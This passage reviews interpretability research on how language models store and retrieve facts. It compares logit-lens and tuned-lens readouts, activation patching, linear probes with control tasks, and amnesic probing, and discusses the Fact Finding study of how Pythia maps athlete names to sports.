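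To measure how much each source matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed only its direct contribution to the logits, so that later components could not compensate. On the country prompts, the loss rose by 250% without the subject heads and by 710% without the relation heads. But removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17% on sports prompts, and removing the relation heads raised it by 11% on prompts about a food's main nutrient. The four-part account may therefore describe some relations better than others.

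They also used individual heads as readouts. Applying W_U W_O W_V to the state at the last subject token shows what a head would write if it attended only to that token. This is a linear probe whose weights come from the model, so it needs no training. One head returned "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Another returned "tennis" for Roger Federer, and a third returned "Cambridge" for Stephen Hawking. Some results were wrong, such as "Swedish" ranking above "Danish" for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr.

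The plain logit lens shows a mixture of associations in the subject state, while these heads can pick out a country, a sport or a university from it. The evidence comes from a small set of well-known, clear-cut facts and from heads that already had a strong effect on the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also cite Hernandez and colleagues (2023), who decoded facts from subject states with linear maps trained for the purpose.

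### Late crystallization

At the end of the prompt, the answer can be hard to find until the last layer. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) records the first layer at which the logit lens ranks the first token of the correct answer among the top ten. If an answer doesn't reach the top ten at any intermediate layer, Gao assigns it to the final layer and calls this late crystallization. The formula for this layer doesn't specify a token position, but the argument is about how facts are extracted at the last prompt token.

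The main test used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. As a control, Gao ran the same measurement on a task in which the model classifies texts as positive or negative.

| Model | Late answers, factual questions | Late answers, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 49.5% |
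| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 2.0% |

The result doesn't depend on the cutoff of ten words. When Gao counted the top hundred, 64.7% of the answers in Qwen2.5-7B still didn't appear before the final layer. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, 98.2% of the answers didn't reach the top ten before the final layer.

A tuned lens gave nearly the same rate for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.7%, and Gao concludes that the logit lens did not cause the result. However, the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of the questions. Questions that are late under both lenses have the same layer under both, so they make up at most 74.9% of the total. At least 11.0% are therefore late only under the logit lens, and at least 10.8% only under the tuned lens. For about a fifth of the questions, whether the answer was readable depended on which lens Gao used. The averages also differ,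 and imply that answers that appeared early did so around layer 23 with the logit lens and around layer 8 with the tuned lens.

Gao takes the low sentiment rates in Qwen and Mistral as evidence that late crystallization is specific to factual recall. But the rates could also be low because a choice between two labels is much easier to read than an open question, since there are so few words for the model to promote. Gao excludes Pythia and Gemma from the comparison because they couldn't do the sentiment task. Their results expose a weakness in the measure, which gave 100% for these models even though they had no right answer to read.

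The same problem could inflate the factual rates. Gao included every question, whether or not the model could answer it, and in a multiple-choice version Qwen, Llama and Mistral chose the correct answer only 19% to 22% of the time. The final-layer category also combines answers that appear at the last layer with answers that never appear at all. Many reference answers in TruthfulQA are whole sentences, so the token that Gao tracked may be a word such as "The", which carries no information about the fact. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions, the rate fell to 37.3%. The figures show that expected answers often don't appear when the lens is applied to the middle layers, but they don't measure how often a model has recalled a fact that the lens can't read.

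Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, avoided part of this problem by keeping only facts that each model could complete correctly. They repeated and extended a study by Ortu and colleagues (2024) whose prompts begin with a false statement, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can then recall "Apple" or copy "Google". The researchers applied the logit lens at several positions and tracked the logits of both words.

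In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found practically no signal for either word in the first 15 of 32 layers, and only a slow rise up to layer 20. The last layer alone accounted for about half of the final logits. In Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, the early layers had a weak signal rather than almost none. They suspect that the logit lens may be unreliable for Llama and suggest trying a tuned lens. Their interventions lend this some support. Turning off the head they had identified with the logit lens as responsible for copying, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%.

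The results also depended on the position of the readout. In both larger models, the signal for the true answer was stronger at the last word of the first "iPhone was developed by" than at "iPhone". This is expected, because at that point the model has processed an ordinary factual prompt, has not yet reached "Google", and should predict "Apple" next. In GPT-2 small, the true answer stood out at the subject, but mainly in prompts about products whose names contain the maker, such as the "Honda Aviator". A readout at the subject can therefore succeed by repeating part of the name. This may also have raised the attributes rate, although the low scores of the averaged embeddings suggest that it explains only a small part of that rate.

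### Causal effects and readouts by position

The table lists these readings next to causal effects at the same positions. The figure for restoring layer 15 comes from Meng and colleagues, and the one for restoring layers 30 to 34 comes from Li and Janson.

| Position | Model and layers | Causal effect | Logit lens | Other readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | GPT-2 XL, embeddings | Giving later attention these or other early subject states lowers extraction by up to half | 4.1% of the top 50 words are related to the subject | None tried |
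| Last subject token | GPT-2 XL, middle and upper layers | Restoring layer 15 adds 8.7 points to the answer's probability; blocking attention to the subject lowers it by up to 60% | Up to about half of the top 50 words are related; the answer's average rank is 999.5 | In Pythia-2.8b, heads used as probes return countries, sports and universities |
| Last prompt token | Llama 3.1 8B, layers 1 to 15 | Not measured | Practically no signal for the answer | None tried |
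| Last prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B, all layers before the last | Not measured for whole states | 85.9% of correct answers stay outside the top ten | Tuned lens: 85.7% stay outside the top ten |
| Last prompt token | GPT-2 XL, upper layers | Restoring attention in layers 30 to 34 recovers 42.6% of the lost probability | At least one attention output ranks the answer first in 68.2% of prompts | None tried |

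## Why can a hidden state decide the answer and still be unreadable?

Restoring the middle-layer state at "Needle" can bring back the answer "Seattle", even though the logit lens may rank hundreds of other words above "Seattle" in that state. Several mechanisms could explain this, and whether a better readout will help depends on which one is responsible. It will find the answer if the state holds it in a format the logit lens can't read, but not if the state doesn't hold the answer at all.

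### The subject comes before the question

Because of the causal mask, the state at "Needle" is the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of", "is in the country of" or "was designed by the architect". A readout of that state therefore gives the same ranking of words for all three prompts, and its top word can be the right answer to at most one of them.

The state can still decide all three answers. Suppose it has six coordinates, a pair for each attribute:

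h(Space Needle) = (1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0)

h(Eiffel Tower) = (0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1)

The first pair is (1, 0) for Seattle and (0, 1) for Paris. The second pair distinguishes the USA from France in the same way, and the third distinguishes the architects Graham and Sauvestre. Each relation corresponds to a map that copies one pair and drops the others:

M_city · h(Space Needle) = (1, 0), which means Seattle

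M_country · h(Space Needle) = (1, 0), which means the USA

M_architect · h(Space Needle) = (1, 0), which means Graham

A lens that scores each word by its own coordinate gives "Seattle", "USA" and "Graham" the same score. Each correctly answers some question about the tower, but the scores don't show which one will answer the prompt. Researchers have estimated relation maps of this kind from real models.

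*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement in a synthetic task where each of N subjects has a random attribute for each of R relations. It proves that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions. Each subject's embedding stacks its R attributes, and the MLP selects the one for the queried relation. With R fixed, going from a thousand subjects to a million only about doubles the dimension. Small transformers trained by gradient descent found similar solutions, with subject embeddings close to a sum of one attribute vector per relation. A trained MLP still selected the right attributes when it was frozen and given suitable embeddings for an entirely new set of facts, so it had learned how to select attributes rather than memorising particular facts.

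In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) moved whole hidden states between prompts in four pretrained models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for capitals, languages, plurals, chemical symbols and similar items. When two prompts differed only in the subject, such as France and Japan, moving the state at the subject token in early and middle layers switched the answer 90% to 100% of the time. Moving the state at the last prompt token in early layers switched it about 2.4% of the time. In late layers the pattern reversed, with success rates of 2% to 4% at the subject token and 88% to 97% at the last token.

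A similar problem arises at the last token, because information about the relation takes effect there before information about the subject. Agarwal took the last-token state from a prompt about the language of Japan and put it into a prompt about the capital of France. At the middle layer where this worked best in each model, 79% to 86% of such transfers made the model apply the first prompt's relation to the second prompt's subject, which in this example gives "French". At most 11% produced the first prompt's answer, "Japanese". The transferred state determined what kind of answer the model gave without containing either answer.

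This may explain some of the late answers that Gao found with the logit lens. In Llama-3-8B, the relation began to control the output at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. Dotsinski and colleagues had found little sign of the answer up to about layer 20 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that the lens may have failed in those layers because the answer was not there yet.

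Masked diffusion language models offer a test of this explanation. They fill in blanks and have no causal mask, so the subject state can depend on the question. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports restoration experiments on 194 examples. The effect at the subject stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 through layers 1 to 24, while the effect at the blank was near zero. The two effects crossed only around layers 25 to 28, so the late transfer isn't limited to models with a causal mask. Restoration experiments can't show whether the subject states in these models already contain the requested attribute, so a natural next step would be to probe for it.

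### A key that later weights complete

A subject state might not contain any attributes either. Twenty binary digits can give each of 1,048,576 subjects a different code. If the state at "Needle" contained only such a code, a later MLP could detect it and add the vector for "Seattle". Replacing the code would change every answer about the Space Needle, but nobody could read "Seattle" from the code without the MLP's lookup table.

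Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a design of this kind. It needs few embedding dimensions, but the number of neurons in its MLP grows with N × R, the number of facts. The same facts can therefore be stored in the subject vectors or in later weights, and a linear readout can recover them only from the subject vectors.

A researcher can distinguish the two cases by training a linear probe on some subjects and testing it on others. What the probe learned from the Eiffel Tower will help with the Space Needle if the vectors contain the city in a consistent form, but not if they are arbitrary codes. Success on the training subjects proves little, because a linear probe can usually fit any labels when the state has more dimensions than there are subjects.

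Freezing the later MLPs is another test, because a hidden state that works as a key can't produce the answer without their weights. By that test, the low-layer states that Meng and colleagues restored appear to work more like keys.

### A change of coordinates

The information may also be present in a direction that the readout doesn't expect. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the unembedding has four words:

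Seattle = (0, 1), London = (1, 0), Paris = (−1, 0), Rome = (0, −1)

The state after layer 15 is (1, 0), and the remaining layers turn every state 90 degrees anticlockwise:

R · (x, y) = (−y, x), so R · (1, 0) = (0, 1)

They can do this by addition, as a transformer must, since (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1). The final logits are 1 for "Seattle" and 0 for "London", so the model answers "Seattle". The logit lens skips the rotation and applies the unembedding to (1, 0), which gives logits of 0 for "Seattle" and 1 for "London".

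If an experimenter replaces the state with (0, 1), the model's answer changes to "Paris" and the lens's top word changes to "Seattle". The lens is wrong both times, even though the state completely determines the answer. Rotating the state before applying the unembedding corrects every reading.

A tuned lens can learn such a rotation from other prompts. If it recovers the answer where the logit lens fails, the logit lens probably failed because the state was in different coordinates. This seems to have been the case in the GPT-Neo layers that Belrose and colleagues tested. If the later layers transform the state differently from prompt to prompt, a single matrix can't undo all the changes. Some newer readouts instead derive the translation from the later layers themselves.

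### Overlapping directions and non-linear codes

Superposition is the representation of more features than a vector has dimensions. The features then can't all have perpendicular directions, so they interfere with one another. For example, a plane has room for three directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only a is active, the dot products of the state with a, b and c are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero identifies a correctly. If a and b are both active, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are still detectable but weaker. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero and the state no longer shows which features are active. The scheme works only when few features are active at once.

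Models likely store facts in superposition. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) guess that GPT-3 stores more facts than it has neurons (4.7 million). A hidden state also rarely has to hold facts about different people at once. At "Jordan", it may have to encode Michael Jordan's sport but not Babe Ruth's, so the two facts can share directions with little interference.

Superposition makes single coordinates and single neurons hard to interpret, because each contributes to many features. A linear probe may still work, since it can add up evidence from every coordinate. Researchers can look for superposition by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the dictionary contains many interpretable directions that don't match single neurons, the features were distributed across neurons.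 Nanda and colleagues regard the success of this method in other studies as strong evidence that superposition is the norm.

A linear probe can also fail because the state encodes the answer non-linearly. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean Seattle, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean Paris. The city depends on whether the two signs match. No straight line separates the two cities, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four states correctly. An MLP or a non-linear probe can read this code. But a non-linear probe's success is harder to interpret, because a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the answer from the subject's identity instead of finding it in the state.

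### Contents without a one-word name

The logit lens can return only single tokens, because the unembedding has one vector for each token. There is no vector for "Pietro Mennea", or for the instruction "answer with a capital city" that Agarwal's experiments suggest the last-token state carries in the middle layers. A state that encodes a name or instruction like these may look like a mixture of loosely related words even if its content is simple.

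The remedy is a readout that can return more than one token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) generalises the logit lens in this way with the Entity Lens, which uses learned task vectors to make the model write out a complete name for a given state. The paper also describes a linear map trained to go from subject states to object states. The map's output counts as correct only if the full name matches, whereas some earlier work checked only the first token. If an extended lens returns the name and the logit lens doesn't, the logit lens failed partly because it can return only single tokens. However, reading "Space Needle" from a state still wouldn't explain how the model gets from the tower to the answer, Seattle.

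### One effect for a whole vector

Activation patching usually replaces every number in a state. With the six-coordinate vectors above, swapping the Space Needle for the Eiffel Tower changes the city, the country and the architect together. We can't tell from the size of the effect on "Seattle" which pair of coordinates caused it. A readout might return the architect, which the state does encode but which played no part in the answer about the city.

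Researchers can test this by replacing one part at a time. If swapping the first pair changes "Seattle" to "Paris" and leaves the other two answers unchanged, that pair is causally specific to the city. In a real model, the researcher has to find the right directions first. Makelov and colleagues showed that directions found by gradient descent on the output can activate a dormant pathway. *Fact Finding*, from Google DeepMind, argues that the directions of a trained probe don't raise this concern, because the probe is trained on labels and not to change the output.

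### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* studied how Pythia 2.8B gets from the tokens of an athlete's name to the sport they play. Nanda and colleagues gave the model the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, a filter that probably let in some lucky guesses. They chose people because many share a first name or surname, so the model usually has to combine the tokens to identify the person.

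Working backwards from the answer, the researchers replaced each component's output at the last token with its output for an athlete in another sport, and measured only the direct effect on the logits. A few attention heads had notably large effects, and these read mostly from the last token of the name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16. The researchers combined its matrices with the unembedding vectors for the three sports to build a linear probe without any training. This probe could replace everything the model does from layer 16 onwards and still give the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

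They then applied the layer-16 probe to earlier layers, correcting only for each layer's average state. Accuracy reached about 90% at layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. The probe would have failed at layer 6 if the coordinates for sports had rotated substantially between layers 6 and 16, so a change of coordinates isn't a major obstacle for these facts in this model.

The example about golf comes before the athlete's name, so the state at "Jordan" could in principle already depend on the question. To check, the team gave the model the name alone, and accuracy dropped only a little. The model apparently looks up the sport whenever the name appears, even without a question about it. Removing attention from layer 2 upwards also did little damage, but removing it in layer 0 or 1 did severe damage, because those layers combine the parts of the name.

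| What remains of the model | Correct sports |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Layers below 16, then the probe | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, MLPs up to layer 15, then the probe | 94% |
| The same, with MLPs only up to layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% |
| Two-token names only: a sum of two name vectors, MLPs 2 to 6, then the probe | 86% |

The full model scores 100% because of the filter, and the last row uses a different set of athletes from the others. In that version, the input is one vector for the first name plus one for the surname. Five MLPs with about 50,000 neurons convert this sum into a state from which the probe can read the sport.

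### Hypotheses about the lookup

The five MLPs have to do something non-linear. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but the model shouldn't conclude from this that an unknown Michael Duncan does too.

The simplest proposal was single-step detokenization, in which individual neurons recognise a combination of tokens and output every known fact about the person. A neuron can do this with

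ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan, and 0 for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. To allow for superposition, the hypothesis let each neuron respond to many names and each name activate many neurons.

The Google DeepMind team derived three predictions from this and found evidence against all of them. One was that the MLPs work in parallel, but blocking the connections between them harmed performance, especially the connections from the MLP in layer 2. Another was that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, but for nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of ablating individual neurons were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, which may reflect only that both answers are years.

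The third prediction was that neurons that feed the extracting head compute the combination themselves. The team measured this by comparing a neuron's average activation E on four groups of names:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

The excess is 1 for the neuron above and 0 for any neuron that only adds up evidence from the two tokens. In the median case, the neuron's activation function accounted for about 23% of the excess. Most of it was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun combining the names.

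The team then tested a two-stage hypothesis they call hash and lookup. Under this hypothesis, early MLPs turn each name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later MLPs match the codes to sports. In its strong form, the hypothesis implies that no sport can be read from the coding layers and that those layers process famous and unknown names alike. But a probe tested on athletes outside its training data improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, and the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names as early as layer 1.

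One result did favour the hypothesis. If an MLP simply added up the contributions of the first name and the surname, its outputs would satisfy

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

Most of the MLPs went 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking this pattern completely. The team concluded that the strong form is false and that a weaker form, with some lookup in the coding layers, may be partly true but is very hard to falsify.

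They did find one neuron with a recognisable role, in layer 5, which distinguished baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 89.3%. Setting it to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. But on Wikipedia the neuron also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links". Part of its function was to amplify information about baseball that earlier layers had produced.

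### Opaque states and opaque computations

In *Fact Finding*, a linear probe can read the sport from the state after layer 6, and the earlier states are partly readable too. But the team couldn't explain the computation that produces the sport in terms of meaningful steps that show why the five MLPs turn one sum of name vectors into basketball and another into baseball.

A researcher can also understand a computation whose hidden state is unreadable. If the state contains an arbitrary code and the researcher has the table that assigns cities to codes, each step of the computation is clear, although the state alone reveals nothing about cities. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism can't be understood, just as a probe that works on a computation's output doesn't explain the computation.

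Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", much as the embedding table produces a vector for a single token. Researchers can then study which attributes the resulting state contains and how later layers use them. This fits the design by Ravfogel and colleagues, where the subject vectors contain the facts and a simple mechanism selects among them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to verify that one has found every fact the early MLPs add without understanding how those MLPs work.

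### Must a lookup be uninterpretable?

In the fourth post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argues that pure memorisation leaves no meaningful intermediate steps to find. They call a task pure memorisation if the training examples don't help with new ones beyond showing how common each answer is. A network that classifies images can build on edges, which many images share. But if a team's players have nothing in common that predicts the team, there is no useful shared property for an intermediate state to represent. It can carry irrelevant properties, such as "first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of individual cases, such as

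3 · is_LeBron_James + 1 · is_Aaron_Judge + …

Each neuron is a table of this kind over the known names, and the network's output is the sum of such tables. This description is exact, but it explains no more than a list of the answers would.

The argument depends on how much of the task is pure memorisation. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" in most cases and memorise exceptions such as "children", so a meaningful intermediate step may exist for the rule but not for the exceptions. The sports task also allows some guessing, because a surname or a name's cultural origin can hint at the answer. The team believes that guessing from such hints would be far less accurate than the model is, and that the model relies mostly on memorisation.

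The empirical support is limited. Nanda and colleagues studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, which they note leaves the mechanism underdetermined. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers and found them no easier to interpret. When a commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that these results were missing from the post, the team explained that they had omitted them because they were uniformly negative. After six to seven months of full-time work, the team suspected that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from ruling out that it could be interpreted.

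LawrenceC broadly agreed with the pessimism. Language models can reproduce canary strings, which have no structure to discover because they are random sequences that developers place in documents to detect whether a model trained on them. He hoped that interesting or dangerous behaviour depends on circuits that use the facts, and that researchers could understand those circuits without knowing how the model retrieves each fact. Another commenter, WCargo, asked whether the five MLPs all performed the same computation in different overlapping directions. Nanda replied that the layers build on one another, since blocking the connections between them causes damage.

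A third, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining the early MLPs to give one athlete a different sport, to see which weights change. Nanda objected that training might leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one on top, the same problem that weakens ROME as evidence of where a fact is stored. In a later review of the project, he called the results "fairly negative" and recommended alternatives such as transcoders, which are more interpretable substitutes for an MLP.

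Work on constructed networks gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) presents a recipe for setting the weights of a fact-storing MLP without gradient descent. The resulting MLPs come within a factor of 6 to 10 of the capacity of trained ones, and the number of weights they need grows in proportion to F log F for F facts. Someone who knows the recipe can explain how the network stores a fact even if no single neuron has a meaning. This explanation differs in kind from the step-by-step circuits that the Google DeepMind team argued against, so both claims can be true. Trained models may also store facts in some other way.

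Researchers may be able to identify memorised content without explaining how the model retrieves it. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* measures how strongly the model's loss over a dataset responds to small changes in the weights. Changing the weights along directions used for memorised content affects only a few examples, so the loss is nearly flat in those directions. Directions used for general mechanisms affect many examples and have higher curvature. Goodfire uses this difference to edit the weights and suppress memorisation without first working out what any neuron represents.

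## Does readable information take part in the computation?

A model can look up a fact through hidden states that nobody can read. A probe can also find a property in a hidden state where the model doesn't use it. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

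A transformer's hidden states are likely to contain readable information that later layers ignore, since training doesn't penalise it. For example, attention may bring a mixture of facts about the Space Needle to the state at "of", so a probe might recover the tower's height there even though the prompt asks for its city.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may also succeed because it has memorised part of the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes used the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built on recurrent networks, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 31. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that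 predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word.

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

An MLP probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's success is therefore better evidence about ELMo. Reducing the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

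Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to the control task because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real linguistic task. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag.

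Researchers can adapt the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a given state will recover the right answer. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

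Passing a control task is evidence that the information came from the state. Finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

### Removing what a probe can find

Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing for this purpose. It deletes a property from the hidden states as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove each direction w that the classifier relies on, by replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w has length one.
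3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

The experiments measured how well BERT, a model that fills in blanks, still predicted words after selected directions were removed from its last layer. As a control, the same number of random directions were removed. In the first experiment, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal because the words were visible in the input.

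| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction, before and after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% → 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% → 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% → 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% → 83.1% | 92.6% |
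| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% → 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% → 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's states contain readable information about where phrases begin and end, but deleting it did no harm. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion.

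The result for grammatical dependencies is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in this version of BERT, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This fully restored word-prediction accuracy for coarse parts of speech but raised it only to 73.8% for dependencies, so the procedure had also deleted other information in the dependency case.

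"Unused" here applies to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words and BERT had to guess them from context, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The information may therefore matter slightly in the task BERT was trained on.

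### Variables that the output doesn't receive

It is difficult to say which variables a model should need for natural text. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as "([{}])". To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open. The number of open brackets, called the depth, doesn't determine that type.

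In four harder versions of the task, a linear probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth, yet removing the depth direction left accuracy unchanged. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

They report a similar result for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. Removing an eight-dimensional distance subspace from the 64-dimensional state lowered performance by 1.5 points, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 48.5. But distance was barely readable in the first place. The probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their errors were larger than those from always guessing the average.

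A further test complicates the claim that the model doesn't use these directions. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys of the second layer, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89 from its normal value of nearly 1. The probes had been trained on states from the end of the network, after attention has already retrieved the bracket type. Removing the directions there would not affect this step, even if the step depends on them.

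Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested what attention actually carries. They trained three small ten-layer transformers from scratch to convert numbers between bases. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model must output one digit:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255/16 rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

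The formula suggests that a model computes the rounded quotient first and then reduces it. After an early layer, a linear probe could recover that quotient at the token for D with an R² of 0.96. A linear model that used only N, B and D reached 0.50, so the probe wasn't relying only on a simple correlation with the inputs. Blocking attention from the output positions to the token for D reduced accuracy to 32%, so the models needed something from that token.

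Darade and Thorat tested what the output positions read from the token for D by replacing the keys and values they read from it, at every layer, with those from another prompt. For example, a prompt with N = 200 and the same B and D has a quotient of 12, so the answer should change from 15 to 12 if the output positions read the quotient. The answer never changed when only N or only B differed. When only D differed, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The token for D thus supplied the output positions with D, although its state also contained a readable quotient.

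Probes could also decode the quotient to a substantial degree from the same networks before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards. Random weights can mix N, B and D in ways that let a linear probe reconstruct the quotient. Darade and Thorat add that a transformer applies the same MLP at every token, so a computation that is useful at the output may also run at the token for D without being used there. They haven't worked out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and those positions might still compute a quotient themselves.

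### Four kinds of evidence about a component

Even if a component is both important and readable, the readable content may not be the reason it is important. In the single-author preprint *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) separates four kinds of evidence and applies them to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B adds and subtracts clock times.

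| Evidence | Test | Result for adding and subtracting times |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the output of the five selected heads to zero | The correct answer's log-probability fell by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of task |
| Decodability | Predict the kind of task from the heads' outputs | 77% to 91% accuracy across Qwen's tasks |
| Same-prompt repair | After the ablation, restore the leading head's normal output | 82% of the damage repaired at the prompt's tokens, 6% at the answer's |
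| Cross-prompt transfer | Move that head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 |

A fall of 1.875 in log-probability divides the probability by about 6.5. Moving the leading head's output transferred something general about the source prompt. In the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the log-probability of the answer in question rose by 1.338. The fourth result therefore doesn't clearly support the reading that the first three might suggest, in which the head's output determines whether later layers add or subtract.

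Eight of the heads and sets of heads that Quirke reports in detail passed the first three tests, with at least 70% of the damage repaired at the prompt's tokens. All eight failed the transfer test, because either the transfer did nothing useful or the controls had a similar effect.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method may be unable to move an instruction that is present. Quirke tested this with a direction known to represent a task. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%, but when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the rate stayed at zero. In a two-layer model trained on addition and subtraction, the method overrode the stated operation in only one of three training runs. The other two had formed no compact state that could be moved. The full transfer test covers only about 8 of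 the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the models lack a transferable state for the operation.

### Reading along a direction and pushing along it

A probe's weights show how to extract a property, which isn't always the same as how the model represents it. Suppose a state is (z + n, n), where z is +1 for Seattle and −1 for Paris, and n is an unrelated quantity. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers z exactly. The second coordinate carries no information about the city, and the probe uses it only to cancel n. Changing the city changes only the first coordinate, but moving the state along (1, −1) also changes n.

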